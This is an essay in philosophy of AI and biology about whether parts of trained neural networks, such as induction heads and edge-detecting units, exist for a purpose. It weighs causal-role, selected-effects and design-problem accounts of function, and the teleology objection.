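# Do the parts of a trained AI system exist for a purpose? Function, success at a task, and the teleology objection

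## What does it mean to say that part of a trained network is for something?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what the parts of trained neural networks do. Researchers often report that a part is for something, such as detecting edges in an image model or repeating an earlier phrase in a language model. Anatomists talk the same way when they say that the eye is for seeing, and there are several rival theories of what justifies this. According to the most widely held theory, the eye is for seeing because seeing helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. A part of a network doesn't obviously survive or reproduce, but it does succeed at a task, and the question is whether that success can justify saying that the part is for something.

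One of the best-studied cases is the induction head. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its task is to predict the next one. An attention head is a small unit, one of many in the network, that gives each earlier position in the text a weight and carries over information from the positions with high weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two such heads working as a pair. A head in an earlier layer copies into each position information about the token just before it. The induction head, in a later layer, uses that information to give high weight to any position that follows an earlier copy of the current token, and then raises the probability of the token at that position. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the pair makes the model more likely to predict B.

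Olsson and colleagues illustrate this with the opening of the first Harry Potter book. "Mrs Dursley" appears twice, and after a third "Mrs" the model becomes more likely to predict "D", the first piece of "Dursley". The same rule, predicting what followed last time, holds for any pair of tokens, so they define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. It must attend to the token that would come next if the pattern continued (prefix matching) and make that token more likely (copying). They also write of "a circuit whose function is to look back over the sequence". In everyday shorthand, the head is for continuing repeated patterns.

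### How a network gets its parts

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in tokens as lists of numbers, transforms them layer by layer using multiplication, addition and a few fixed operations, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. At the start of training, the weights are random, so the predictions are useless.

Training lowers a single number, the training loss, which measures how badly the network does on its task. For a language model this is usually the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the loss on it is about 0.69; at one in a hundred it is about 4.6. The procedure that lowers the loss is gradient descent. For each weight, a computer works out how the loss would change if that weight moved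 slightly, and then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *w* is one weight, *L* is the loss, and *η* is a small number that sets the step size. The computer updates all the weights together on one batch of text, then repeats this on the next batch, and so on for a very large number of steps.

Engineers choose the text, the task and the architecture (the number of layers, the number of heads in each layer and how they connect), but not what any particular head will do. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process rather than the system's capabilities, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the resulting mechanisms. The update rule has no term for copying, and it treats a weight inside a future induction head exactly as it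 treats any other weight.

The question "why is this head there?" has two answers, one about the head and one about its weights. A layer with twelve heads has twelve because an engineer chose that number, and each would still be there if it did nothing useful. Training arranges the weights so that one of the twelve becomes an induction head. (In the models of more than one layer that Olsson and colleagues studied, this arrangement appears abruptly and early in training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) later analysed its timing mathematically in a simplified setting.) A presence explanation accounts for why a component exists, as opposed to what it does now. In a trained network, the arrangement of weights is what needs such an explanation, since the engineer's choice already explains why there is a head to hold them.

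"Component" here means anything in a trained network to which someone ascribes a job: a group of weights, a neuron, an attention head, a circuit made of several heads, or a direction in activation space, which is a pattern across the outputs of many neurons. The term has to be loose because researchers don't agree on the boundaries of a network's parts the way anatomists agree on those of the heart. Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, and that nobody has a settled method for dividing a network into its natural parts.

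### Finding out what a part does

The standard test of a claim about a component is ablation. The researcher removes the component, or replaces its output with zeros or some other uninformative value, and measures how the network's performance changes.

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads, though none on their largest models. They measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, a rough gauge of how much it gains from what it has already read. In small models built only from attention layers, nearly all of that gain appeared to come from induction heads. Most language models also contain blocks of ordinary neurons between the attention layers. For small models of this kind, Olsson and colleagues accept that induction heads contribute to the gain, but consider the evidence that they produce most of it only suggestive.

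Any damage might worsen a network's performance, so an ablation needs a comparison. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave three models, of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights, synthetic token sequences that the models could learn to predict only from the context. When the researchers set the output of every induction head to zero, the two smaller models dropped to chance, while the largest did far worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads, picked at random, hardly changed accuracy.

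That is good evidence that induction heads matter for this sort of prediction, though the method has known weaknesses. If two heads do similar work, removing either one alone can seem harmless. Removing part of a network also puts it in a state that never occurred in training, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that the network may then behave strangely for reasons that have little to do with the missing part.

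### Three senses of "function"

When someone writes that a head has a function, the word can mean a mapping, a contribution or a purpose.

In mathematics, a function is a mapping, a rule that assigns exactly one output to each input. Krohs (2023) notes in *Function*, an encyclopedia article on the concept in biology, that the mathematical and biological senses share only the word's historical roots. Every attention head computes a function in the mathematical sense, even one with random weights, because it turns any given set of numbers into another definite set of numbers. We therefore learn nothing about a head by learning that it has a function of this kind, although it can be very interesting to learn which function it is.

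A component's causal contribution is what it adds to something the whole system can do. The ablations above are evidence about such contributions. A claim about a causal contribution describes the network as it is now, not its history.

Saying that a part has a purpose is a stronger claim. If continuing patterns is the head's purpose, then the head is there to continue patterns and is supposed to do so. Krohs traces the word "function" to the medieval Latin *functio*, the exercise of a public office, and the comparison is still helpful. A judge who never turns up in court is still a judge, but a bad one, because the office comes with expectations that apply even when the holder ignores them.

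It is easy to move from saying what a part contributes to saying what it is for without noticing, and people did so long before neural networks. William Harvey described the circulation of the blood in 1628, in a founding text of physiology, and his readers still disagree about what he meant by the function of the heart. Krohs points out that Harvey treats "action" and "function" as the same thing, and argues that he nowhere gives pumping as the reason hearts exist. Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, quotes a translation in which Harvey calls driving the blood round "the sole and only end" of the heart's movement. A sentence about a circuit "whose function is to look back" can likewise be read as describing either what the circuit contributes or why it exists.

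Interpretability researchers mostly test for contribution, whatever word they use. Sharkey and colleagues say that the field aims to describe the function of network components. They regard these descriptions as hypotheses, say that researchers have too often presented them as conclusions, and propose to check them by testing whether they predict the network's behaviour. That check is sensible, but it can't distinguish an attention head that is there for copying from one that merely copies.

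### What a claim of purpose adds: the heart and its sound

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but nearly everyone agrees that it is for pumping and not for making the sound. Garson uses this example to ask what separates a function from a mere effect. The answers in the literature centre on three things that "the heart is for pumping" conveys and "the heart pumps" does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) lists these as the usual aims of an account of biological function, but adds that not everyone accepts them.

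Saying what a thing is for explains why it is there. To say that hearts are for pumping is to say, roughly, why hearts exist. Explanations that account for a thing by the end or purpose it serves are called teleological, from the Greek *telos*, "end". They seem odd at first, because a heart has to exist before it can pump anything.

Saying that a part is for something also sets a standard for it. A heart that has stopped pumping is failing at something, in a way that a stone is not. Garson's example is glomerulonephritis, a kidney disease in which swelling keeps the kidney from filtering blood properly. Doctors call this a malfunction, which means that the kidney isn't doing what it is supposed to do. A list of what the kidney does would not include that standard.

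Whether an induction head has malfunctioned depends on what it is for. In the Harry Potter passage, the third "Mrs" is followed by "Potter". Olsson and colleagues found that models got worse at predicting this token while induction heads were forming in training, because the models now predicted "Dursley". If the head is for continuing repeated patterns, it worked correctly and the text broke the pattern, but if it is for predicting the next token, it did badly on this occasion. We can't tell which of these is right from a record of the head's behaviour.

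By the definition that Olsson and colleagues use, an induction head that is damaged until it no longer copies stops being an induction head, so no induction head can fail to copy. Philosophers of biology have met the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Paul Davies that if a trait counts as a heart only because it pumps, then one that cannot pump is not a heart, and so cannot be a malfunctioning heart. Ema Sullivan-Bissett replied that structure helps determine whether a trait belongs to the kind. Anyone who wants to speak of a malfunctioning induction head similarly needs another way to identify it, such as by its place in the network or its history.

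A claim of purpose also separates a part's function from its accidental effects. Noses hold up spectacles, and Voltaire made fun of philosophers whose methods would have let them conclude that this is what noses are for. The sound of the heart is useful too. Garson imagines a patient whose life is saved because his doctor hears something wrong, but even then, most people would not say that the heart is for making the sound. Ablation does not help to draw this distinction. Removing a heart stops both the circulation and the thumping, and the experiment alone does not show which of them was the heart's function. Researchers who ablate an attention head choose in advance which performance to measure, and that choice can make one effect look like the head's purpose.

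An induction head can have several effects, which makes it hard to say which one it is for. Olsson and colleagues found heads in a large model that meet the strict definition of an induction head and also do other things. One helps to translate between English, French and German. It scored only 0.20 on their copying test, against 0.89 for a head that simply repeats text, although it did better than that head at prefix matching. Another worked on artificial lists in which each line names a pair, such as a month and an animal, and ends in a number for that kind of pair. It put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the right kind. The translation head might be for copying, with translation as a useful side effect, or the reverse. Olsson and colleagues suggest that there may be only one job here, which is to find something similar earlier in the text and complete the present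 case by analogy, with literal copying as the simplest instance. Even if that describes what the head does, it doesn't settle whether the head is for that job.

### Wright, Cummins, Millikan and Neander

Philosophers have tried to say what makes a claim about function true. Larry Wright's proposal of 1973 set the terms for much of what followed. On his formula, "the function of X is Z" means two things:

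- X is there because it does Z.
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Windscreen wipers are on the car because they clear water, and they clear water as a result of being there. Hearts also fit the formula, if "because" can refer to evolution. Critics soon found cases that fit the formula but do not seem to be functions, yet the idea lasted. Twenty years later, Godfrey-Smith wrote in *Functions* (1993) that much of the literature since had in effect refined it, including work by people who would have denied doing so.

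For the induction head, the second condition is easy to establish. The model continues repeated patterns as a consequence of having the head, and ablation supports that directly. The first condition holds if gradient descent gave the weights their present arrangement because earlier, cruder versions already did a little copying and thereby lowered the loss. Wright's wording requires neither reproduction nor a designer, but leaves open what "it" refers to. Today's heart cannot have brought itself into existence, so in biology "it" has to mean the hearts of ancestors. For a head, "it" could mean the same unit some thousands of training steps earlier.

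Robert Cummins rejected the whole approach in *Functional analysis* (1975), complaining that philosophers had built their accounts on assumptions that nobody had systematically defended. One was that a part's function explains why the part is there. He wrote, in a passage that *Functional Analysis and Etiology* quotes in order to dispute it, that explaining why vertebrates have hearts by what hearts do appeals to "factors which are causally irrelevant" to the heart's presence. On his view, functions explain a capacity of the larger system. A component has the causal-role function of doing something if it can do it, and if a good analysis of how the system exercises some capacity appeals to its doing it. A dog's heart has the function of pumping, relative to an analysis of how the dog gets oxygen and nutrients to its tissues.

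On this account, we have to give up much of what people say about hearts. A heart with a hole in it that cannot keep up the circulation lacks that function, so it is not malfunctioning. The account also applies very widely. A stone in a stream can have the function of making the water eddy, and a part of the body can have a function in bringing about a disease. Krohs explains that Cummins relied on people having no reason to offer such analyses where they teach us nothing.

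It is fairly easy to see that an induction head has a causal-role function. Its function is to find the earlier occurrence and promote what followed, relative to an analysis of how the model predicts repeated text. The translation head has another function relative to an analysis of how the model translates. Relative to an analysis of why the model makes an error at "Mrs Potter", the induction head's function is to promote "D", and this is as fully a function as the others. If damage stops the head from copying, it loses a function but does not fail at anything. These functions don't depend on the head's history, so an engineer who typed in the same weights by hand would make a head with the same functions.

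Other philosophers kept Wright's idea that a function explains why a thing is there, and tied it to selection. On the selected-effects account, an item's function is the past effect for which selection favoured items of its kind, and which explains why the item is there now. Karen Neander (1991) puts this in terms of types and their instances, so that this heart exists because hearts pumped and pumping helped animals survive. Ruth Millikan (1984) prefers lineages to types. Hearts are reproduced indirectly, when animals with hearts produce offspring with hearts, and she calls the resulting series a reproductively established family. A member's "proper function" is what its ancestors did that helped cause it to be produced.

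Both versions keep everything that Cummins gives up. Hearts exist because selection favoured them for pumping, not for the sound they make. A heart that cannot pump still belongs to the family and still has the function of pumping. In *In Defense of Proper Functions*, Millikan attaches considerable importance to the fact that devices cannot always perform their proper functions.

Natural selection did not act on the induction head, and no earlier head produced it, so it has a selected-effects function only if training counts as selection. For training to count, there must be something it selected among and something that corresponds to Neander's type or Millikan's ancestors. If those conditions are met and training favoured the copying, then copying is the head's function. Any side effect that made no difference to the loss is then an accident, like the thump of the heart, and a damaged head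 that no longer copies is malfunctioning. If training does not count as selection, the head has no selected-effects function, however badly the model does without it.

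## Does solving a design problem show that a part exists to solve it?

On the selected-effects account, a component's purpose depends on whether training counts as selection. Researchers often argue for a purpose more directly, starting from the task. An image classifier has to name the object in a photograph. Objects have outlines, so the network needs to find edges, and some units in its first layer respond strongly to edges. It is natural to conclude that those units are there to find edges. In general form, the argument runs:

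1. Engineers trained the system to solve a task T, and it solves T.
2. Solving T requires solving a subproblem S.
3. Component C solves S.
4. Therefore C exists in order to solve S.

Each premise needs more support than it may seem to. T has to be the task that the training loss measures, which may differ from the one the engineers had in mind. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a network can label cows correctly by detecting grass, and we would be wrong to look for the part that recognises cows. The claim that T requires S covers every network that could do the task, so studying one network cannot establish it.

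The claim that C solves S is about a single network, and matching that network's outputs is not enough to support it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask for explanations whose intermediate steps match what happens inside the network. An explanation that only reproduces the outputs could describe an algorithm that the network doesn't use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also allow that some networks have memorised answers or rely on bags of faulty heuristics. Such a network may have no component that solves S.

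Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Earlier philosophers of science tried to explain the presence of organs in much the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel both tied claims about function to explanations of why an organism has a trait. Hempel required the trait to be sufficient for its effect, and Nagel required it to be necessary. If edge-detecting units are merely sufficient for finding edges, a network might find edges some other way, so we can't infer that it has the units. If they are necessary, we can infer that it has them, but this doesn't explain why it has them, just as smoke lets us infer a fire without explaining why the fire started.

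### The dropped screw

Philip Kitcher's *Function and Design* (1993) offers a careful biological model for the argument. Kitcher holds that a thing's function comes from its design, and that natural selection can be a source of design just as somebody's intentions can. Living things face problems, such as how to retain enough water in a desert, and those that cope better leave more offspring. On this design-problem account, a part's function is its contribution to solving a problem set for the whole system, even if selection did not act on the part itself.

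In Kitcher's best-known example, the designer of a machine doesn't realise that it will work only if something connects two of its pieces. While working on it, the designer drops a small screw, which happens to lodge between the two pieces and connects them. Kitcher holds that the screw's function is to connect them, although the designer had no intentions about the screw. The function derives from the designer's intention that the whole machine should work.

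Trained networks seem to fit this example well, since engineers have no intentions about any particular head. If Kitcher is right, a head can still get a function from the task, however it came to be there. Under his account, which is stricter than Cummins's, the induction head's role in the "Mrs Potter" error isn't a function, because it doesn't help with the task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Kitcher among the philosophers who hoped to unite Cummins's notion of function with the historical one by taking the fitness of the whole organism as the thing to explain.

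However, the screw is in the machine because somebody dropped it, not because it makes the connection. So even if Kitcher is right about the screw's function, the screw does not exist in order to connect the two pieces. By Wright's formula, the screw has no function when it lands. A design-problem account can therefore support the claim that C has the function of solving S, but it leaves open why C exists.

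### Hard tasks and few solutions

The claim that a task requires solving a particular subproblem would be easier to defend if hard tasks had few solutions. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that hard tasks do have few solutions. They want to explain why neurons in the brain's visual system respond as they do. They think that even when nobody can find a short formula for how a system works, we can still understand it in functional terms by working out what it has to do and how few forms could do it.

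V1, an early visual area of the cortex, contains many neurons that respond to edges at particular angles. Olshausen and Field trained a single-layer network to transmit images using as little activity as possible, and it developed similar filters without anyone building them in. Later researchers trained deeper networks to sort photographs into a thousand categories. They used no brain data for training, then fitted a linear map that predicted the responses of real neurons from the network's activity. Early layers corresponded to V1, and later layers to later visual areas. Untrained networks, shallower networks and mismatched layers gave worse predictions.

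Cao and Yamins think this match would be a kind of miracle if the task did not really constrain the solution. They conclude that the visual system has these responses "because they are needed for it to perform the task that it does". This is very close to the design-problem argument, applied to a brain instead of a network.

They call the general idea the contravariance principle. The harder the task, the fewer solutions it has, and so the more alike any two successful systems are likely to be. Many networks could learn to tell two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background, and two that succeed might have little in common. Far fewer could learn to sort real photographs into a thousand categories.

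Cao and Yamins count task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. By this definition A can't have more solutions than B, and they acknowledge that the principle is a tautology. But it doesn't follow that the remaining solutions resemble each other. A difficult maze may have only two ways out, on opposite sides. A hard task can also have easy parts. Predicting text is very hard, but there may be several easy ways to continue a repeated phrase or close a bracket, and claims about purpose are usually about components that do small jobs like these.

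Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023), in *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*, propose a general method along these lines, in which neuroscientists train a network on one task and see whether it develops a feature of human perception that nobody built in. For instance, people are much worse at recognising upside-down faces than upright ones, and the drop is larger than for most other objects. Networks trained to recognise faces show a similar drop, while networks trained only on objects hardly do. This suggests that people have the weakness because their visual systems are optimised for recognising faces.

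### Two ways to add round a clock

Modular addition, a small arithmetic task, shows that the second premise can fail. Sums wrap round as hours do, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. Researchers like the task because they can often work out a small network's whole algorithm for it. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks trained on it can learn different algorithms.

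In both of the main ones, the network places each number *a* on a circle, at the angle *wa*. Here *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, where *p* is the number at which the count wraps round and *k* is a whole number that can differ from one trained network to another. The clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two points, which adds their angles:

cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))

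It then gives each candidate answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint lies on the line that bisects the angle between them, and the direction of that line is enough to recover the sum. But the midpoint moves towards the centre as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle, so the scores shrink:

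|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

A network can make up for this by using several circles with different values of *k*, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't nearly opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues found that which algorithm a network learned depended on details such as its architecture and random starting weights. Networks whose attention always weighted the two numbers equally tended to learn the pizza algorithm, while those with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock algorithm. Some networks ran more than one algorithm side by side.

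Suppose a researcher finds a component in a clock network that multiplies the coordinates, and that ablating it ruins the network's performance. Modular addition doesn't require this multiplication, because pizza networks perform the task without it. If we describe the subproblem more loosely, as combining two angles, both kinds of network solve it. But the training examples alone don't require even that, because a network could memorise every sum it sees in training. Only the requirement that the network also get new sums right rules out memorising. A looser description makes it more plausible that every solution has to solve the subproblem, but it explains less about why this component has the form it has.

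### Do networks converge?

Defenders of the contravariance principle can reply that modular addition is too easy to be a fair test. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, have since turned the principle into theorems about hard tasks. Two networks match weakly at a layer if an affine map (a linear map that may also add a constant) turns the activity of one into the activity of the other. They match strongly if their individual units correspond, up to a change of scale. A unit counts as used if the task brings out its nonlinear behaviour and the next layer depends on it.

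Let *m* be the smallest number of used units in a layer with which any network of that architecture can reach a given loss, and let *d* be the number of units in the layer. If two networks that reach this loss match weakly at that layer and at the next, then

share of units that match individually ≥ *m*/*d*

So if a layer has 100 units and any network must use at least 60 of them to succeed at the task, at least 60 have a counterpart in the other network.

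This theorem assumes that the networks are already similar. A further theorem assumes only that they match weakly at the final layer and that they are minimal, roughly meaning that no unit duplicates another. Individual units then match in the earlier layers too, except in a set of networks so small that randomly chosen weights would almost never produce one. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and networks is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard tasks.

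The conditions are demanding, though. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real networks are minimal and whether training steers them towards the exceptions. They suspect that large networks use more of their units than people suppose, because adding capacity keeps lowering the loss. Matching at the final layer also requires more than getting the same answers. In their ideal forms, the clock and pizza algorithms always give the same sum, but the pizza's scores contain an extra factor that depends on the difference between the two numbers, and no single affine map turns one set of scores into the other.

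Experimental results so far are mixed. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2025 result by Huang and colleagues on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Harder tasks made these networks' dynamics more alike but their weights more different. Yamins and Nayebi also cite Wolfram and Schein (2025), who compared several dozen open-weight language models and found similar patterns of activity at corresponding depths.

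That is good evidence of convergence between whole layers, but researchers usually assign purposes to heads, neurons and circuits. In 2020, Wu and colleagues compared language models and found that different architectures could have similar representations overall while their individual neurons differed. They also found that models of the same family were more alike than models of different families, so some of the agreement may come from similar construction. Cao and Yamins see a related difficulty in biology, where we may know of only one solution to a problem because no lineage happened to reach the others.

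### Spandrels and leftovers

Suppose networks do converge, so that every network able to classify photographs has edge detectors. We would then know that edge detectors are unavoidable for this task, but not that they are there to detect edges, because an unavoidable feature can be a by-product.

Gould and Lewontin made this point about biology in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). A dome resting on four round arches leaves four tapering triangular spaces between the arches, whether or not the architect wants them. Gould and Lewontin call these spaces spandrels. In St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the spaces exist for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of dividing organisms into traits and inventing a use for each one, then inventing another when the first explanation failed.

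Our difficulty with upside-down faces may be a by-product of the same kind. If Kanwisher and her colleagues are right, optimisation for recognising faces explains it, but nobody would say that we have it in order to do anything. A good answer to a "why" question can therefore mention a task even when the thing being explained has no purpose.

A defender of the design-problem argument can answer that it covers only parts that help with the task. The thump of the heart doesn't help to circulate the blood, and trouble with upside-down faces doesn't help anyone to recognise a friend. That answer excludes useless by-products, but some by-products are useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the term "exaptation" in 1982 for traits that came to serve a function other than the one for which selection had favoured them, including traits that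 selection had never favoured. The ear bones of mammals, for example, are converted jaw bones (Sterelny and Griffiths 1999, *Sex and Death*). A part like this can help solve a problem without having arisen because of that problem.

Naomi Saphra makes a similar criticism of interpretability research in her essay *Interpretability Creationism* (2023). She objects to the habit of studying only the finished network and explaining its structures by the use they seem to have now, which she compares to explaining organisms without evolution. A structure may be left over from an earlier stage of training or be a side effect of how training works, and studying the finished network may not reveal this.

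People who ignore training can miss a part's purpose or credit it with the wrong one. For example, a head might learn early on to copy repeated phrases, which lowers the loss until other heads learn to do it better. A researcher who ablates that head at the end of training would see no change and conclude that it isn't for anything, although copying explains its weights. Another head may be vital to the finished network for a reason unrelated to how it arose, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that it exists for that reason.

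### Kept because it works

Cao and Yamins accept much of this. They describe their approach as "a kind of methodological adaptationism", a working assumption that strong selection for a task shaped the thing they want to explain. Where that assumption fails, they say, there may be no "why" to find, because the outcome was an accident of history. They claim only that evolution, learning and training shape systems "as if for a purpose". *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) does not make even this claim, and explains the convergence of brains and networks by a chain of constraints, none of which depends on intention or design.

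Defenders have a good reply to the worry about accidents. A screw might fall into the right place by accident in one machine, but not in fifty. Cao and Yamins point out that swimming fins have evolved in several separate lineages, and it would be strange if their repeated evolution had nothing to do with swimming. Luck is similarly a poor explanation if networks with different random starting weights all develop edge detectors. But not all such agreement comes from success at the task. Yamins and Nayebi note that networks with good architectures often predict brain responses well above chance before any training, though usually less well than after it.

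Another reply is that training can build on an accident. In Kitcher's story nobody adjusts the screw after it lands, whereas gradient descent adjusts the weights at every step. If a unit happens to respond weakly to edges at the start, and a stronger response would lower the loss, later updates will tend to strengthen that response. By the end of training, the unit detects edges as well as it does because detecting them lowered the loss.

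Philosophers of biology have proposed accounts of function that allow for histories like this. Sterelny and Griffiths ask why the first of many selection pressures on a trait should have a special status. In *Etiological Theories of Function*, Buller (1998) distinguishes a strong historical theory of function, which requires selection for the trait, from a weak one, which requires only that the trait contributed to the fitness of ancestors and so helped to bring about its own reproduction. If something like the weak theory can apply to training, a defender need not show that the component was ever selected over an alternative.

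I think this is the strongest reply, but it relies on the component's history, which is not part of the four-step argument. The reply also doesn't cover every part that survives training. If the loss doesn't depend on a weight, the gradient for that weight is zero, and plain gradient descent leaves it unchanged. A part can therefore survive training even if its effects did nothing to keep it there.

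Two hypothetical image classifiers each have an edge-detecting unit in the first layer, and each does much worse at its task when a researcher ablates that unit. In one network, the unit at first responded weakly to edges, and thousands of updates strengthened that response because this lowered the loss. In the other, the engineers left the first layer at its random starting values and trained only the later layers. One unit happened to respond to edges, and the later layers came to rely on it. Both units succeed at the same subproblem, and on Kitcher's account both have the function of detecting edges. But only the unit that training strengthened is there, in its present form, because it succeeded. The other unit's weights were set at random and would be the same if they had turned out to be useless. To discover this difference, researchers need a record of training, because ablating units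 in the finished networks won't show it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight and gradient during training.

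## What is the teleology objection?

One of the two edge-detecting units has its present form because it detected edges. Saying that this unit exists in order to detect edges is a teleological explanation, a kind that many biologists and philosophers distrust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four reasons that the biologist Ernst Mayr gave for this distrust in 1988. Such explanations seem to require a special life force, let the future cause the past, conflict with mechanistic explanation, and attribute minds to things that have none.

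Mayr's worry about mechanism depended on a life force and on backward causation. Nobody proposes a life force for a network that runs on multiplication and addition, so the remaining worries are about backward causation and hidden minds. Philosophers have added a worry about norms and another about whether what a thing does can explain why it is there. "The teleology objection" can mean any of these four, and an answer to one doesn't necessarily answer the others.

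### Backward causation

Plants use chlorophyll to capture energy. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, ask how producing energy could explain why the chlorophyll exists, given that the chlorophyll has to come first. The same argument applies to a component of a network:

1. If component C exists in order to do F, then C's doing F is a cause of C's existence.
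2. C cannot do F until it exists.
3. No cause comes later than its effect.
4. Therefore C does not exist in order to do F.

Capraru raises a worse problem in *Teleological functional explanations*, which is that the effect may never happen. Sperm exist to fertilise eggs, but most never do, and most fire alarms never warn anyone of a dangerous fire. Similarly, a language model might never process repetitive text after training, in which case no later success could explain why its induction head exists.

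The argument refutes "this head exists because it succeeds at copying" if the success is the one we observe today, because nothing a model does after training can have given it the weights it had when training ended. But it doesn't refute a claim about past successes. The computer calculates the gradient from the current weights and the current batch of text, even though the gradient may sound like a forecast of what a change in the weights would do. If a head already copies a little at one step, and copying more would lower the loss, the update will tend to make it copy more at the next, so what the head did earlier helps explain its later weights.

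Selected-effects theories give the same kind of explanation across generations. Garson describes the pattern as cyclical, since past hearts pumped and later hearts exist partly as a result. The explanation also covers failures, since a sperm that fertilises nothing still exists because earlier sperm succeeded.

Something's present success can explain why it continues to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a family of "organisational" accounts, on which the heart has the function of pumping because pumping maintains the whole animal, including the heart, whose cells need oxygen from the blood. A trained network does not maintain itself this way, because running it normally leaves its weights unchanged, whether its answers are good or bad.

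García-Valdecasas and Deacon accept that selected-effects theory keeps causes before their effects, but they think it only postpones the problem. In their view, natural selection is a passive filter that blocks or lets through traits that already work. The theory explains the heart's function by what earlier hearts did, but those hearts must have been pumping before selection could favour them. The same question then arises about the earlier hearts, and so on, which García-Valdecasas and Deacon call a vicious regress. They prefer to define function by the work an organism does to resist decay. On that definition, a stored file of weights presumably has no functions.

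In a network, the regress at least ends, because training begins with random weights. If a head has a slight tendency to copy at that point, this is luck. A defender of selected-effects theory can say that the first trace of copying had no function, and that copying became the head's function once it had helped to shape the later weights. This is coherent, but it means that a new trait has no function when it first appears, however useful it is, and critics of the theory have long objected to that.

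### Hidden minds

One traditional way to avoid backward causation is to bring in a mind. If I exercise for the sake of my health, my future health doesn't cause me to exercise, but my wanting it does, and the wanting comes first. Birch (2009), in *Teleological Explanation*, gives the example of a kettle, which has a heating element because a designer intended the element to boil water. If purposes always work like this, there is a simple argument against purposes in a network:

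1. A thing has a purpose only if it has a mind or a mind gave it that purpose.
2. Component C has no mind, and no mind gave it a purpose.
3. Therefore C has no purpose.

In biology, people who accept premise 1 face an awkward choice. Thomas Aquinas concluded that God must direct mindless things towards their ends, as an archer directs an arrow. On Garson's reading, Kant treated purpose as a guide to research. We may study an organism as if someone had designed it, and this may suggest good hypotheses, but the design isn't part of the explanation. Cao and Yamins are close to this position when they write that training shapes systems "as if for a purpose".

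Selected-effects theorists reject premise 1, and some biologists did so long before them. Charles Sherrington wrote in 1906 that purpose in a reflex no longer counted as evidence of a mental process. When Konrad Lorenz said that cats have sharp claws to catch mice with, he meant only that catching mice helped cats survive, so selection produced cats with such claws. Capraru adds that human purposes need a natural explanation too, so tracing every purpose to a mind would still leave purpose unexplained.

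Networks are an unusual case because they have designers. The engineers who train a language model want it to predict text, and their intention helps to explain why the model exists without backward causation or anything supernatural. But that intention is about the whole model. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* explains that an artefact's function bears on why it is there through its maker's intentions, and nobody had the induction head in mind the way the kettle's designer had the heating element in mind.

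Premise 2 is therefore false of the model but true of the head, at least if giving something a purpose requires having that thing in mind. Someone who accepts premise 1 but still thinks the head has a purpose must explain how a purpose can pass from a system to a part that nobody thought about, as Kitcher believed it passed to the dropped screw. Someone who rejects premise 1 must show that the history of training can give the head a purpose, as the designer's intention does for the heating element.

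Researchers can also suggest a mind by their choice of verb. García-Valdecasas and Deacon criticize a description of brain development in which a mechanism "decides" which connections between neurons to keep. Such language does little harm if the writer can replace it with a description of the process and lose nothing. "The head exists in order to copy" passes that test only if some fact about training can replace "in order to".

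### Norms

A manufacturer also provides a standard for a product. A broken camera is one that can't do what its manufacturer made it for, but Garson asks what could play the manufacturer's part for a kidney. Why is a kidney supposed to filter blood, when it could equally be supposed to form stones, or to do nothing? The objection generalises this question:

1. If C is for doing F, then C is supposed to do F, and something is wrong with it if it can't.
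2. Facts about causes, including everything that happened in training, tell us what happens and not what is supposed to happen.
3. Therefore no facts about causes can make it true that C is for doing F.

Naturalists reply that "supposed to" can mean less than the argument requires. For Millikan, whom Capraru follows here, a norm is any measure that actual things can depart from, and even a numerical average counts. One such measure for hearts is what past hearts did that led to more hearts. They pumped blood, so a heart that doesn't pump falls short of that norm. For an induction head, the measure could be the effect that shaped its weights in training.

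If "supposed to" means only this, then causes can set a standard and premise 2 is false. If it means something stronger, so that a heart that fails is doing what it ought not to do, premise 2 may well be true. But then premise 1 is doubtful, because people who say that the heart is for pumping don't usually mean that it has an obligation to pump. A head that continues a repeated insult may meet the standard set by its training history even if we object to the insult.

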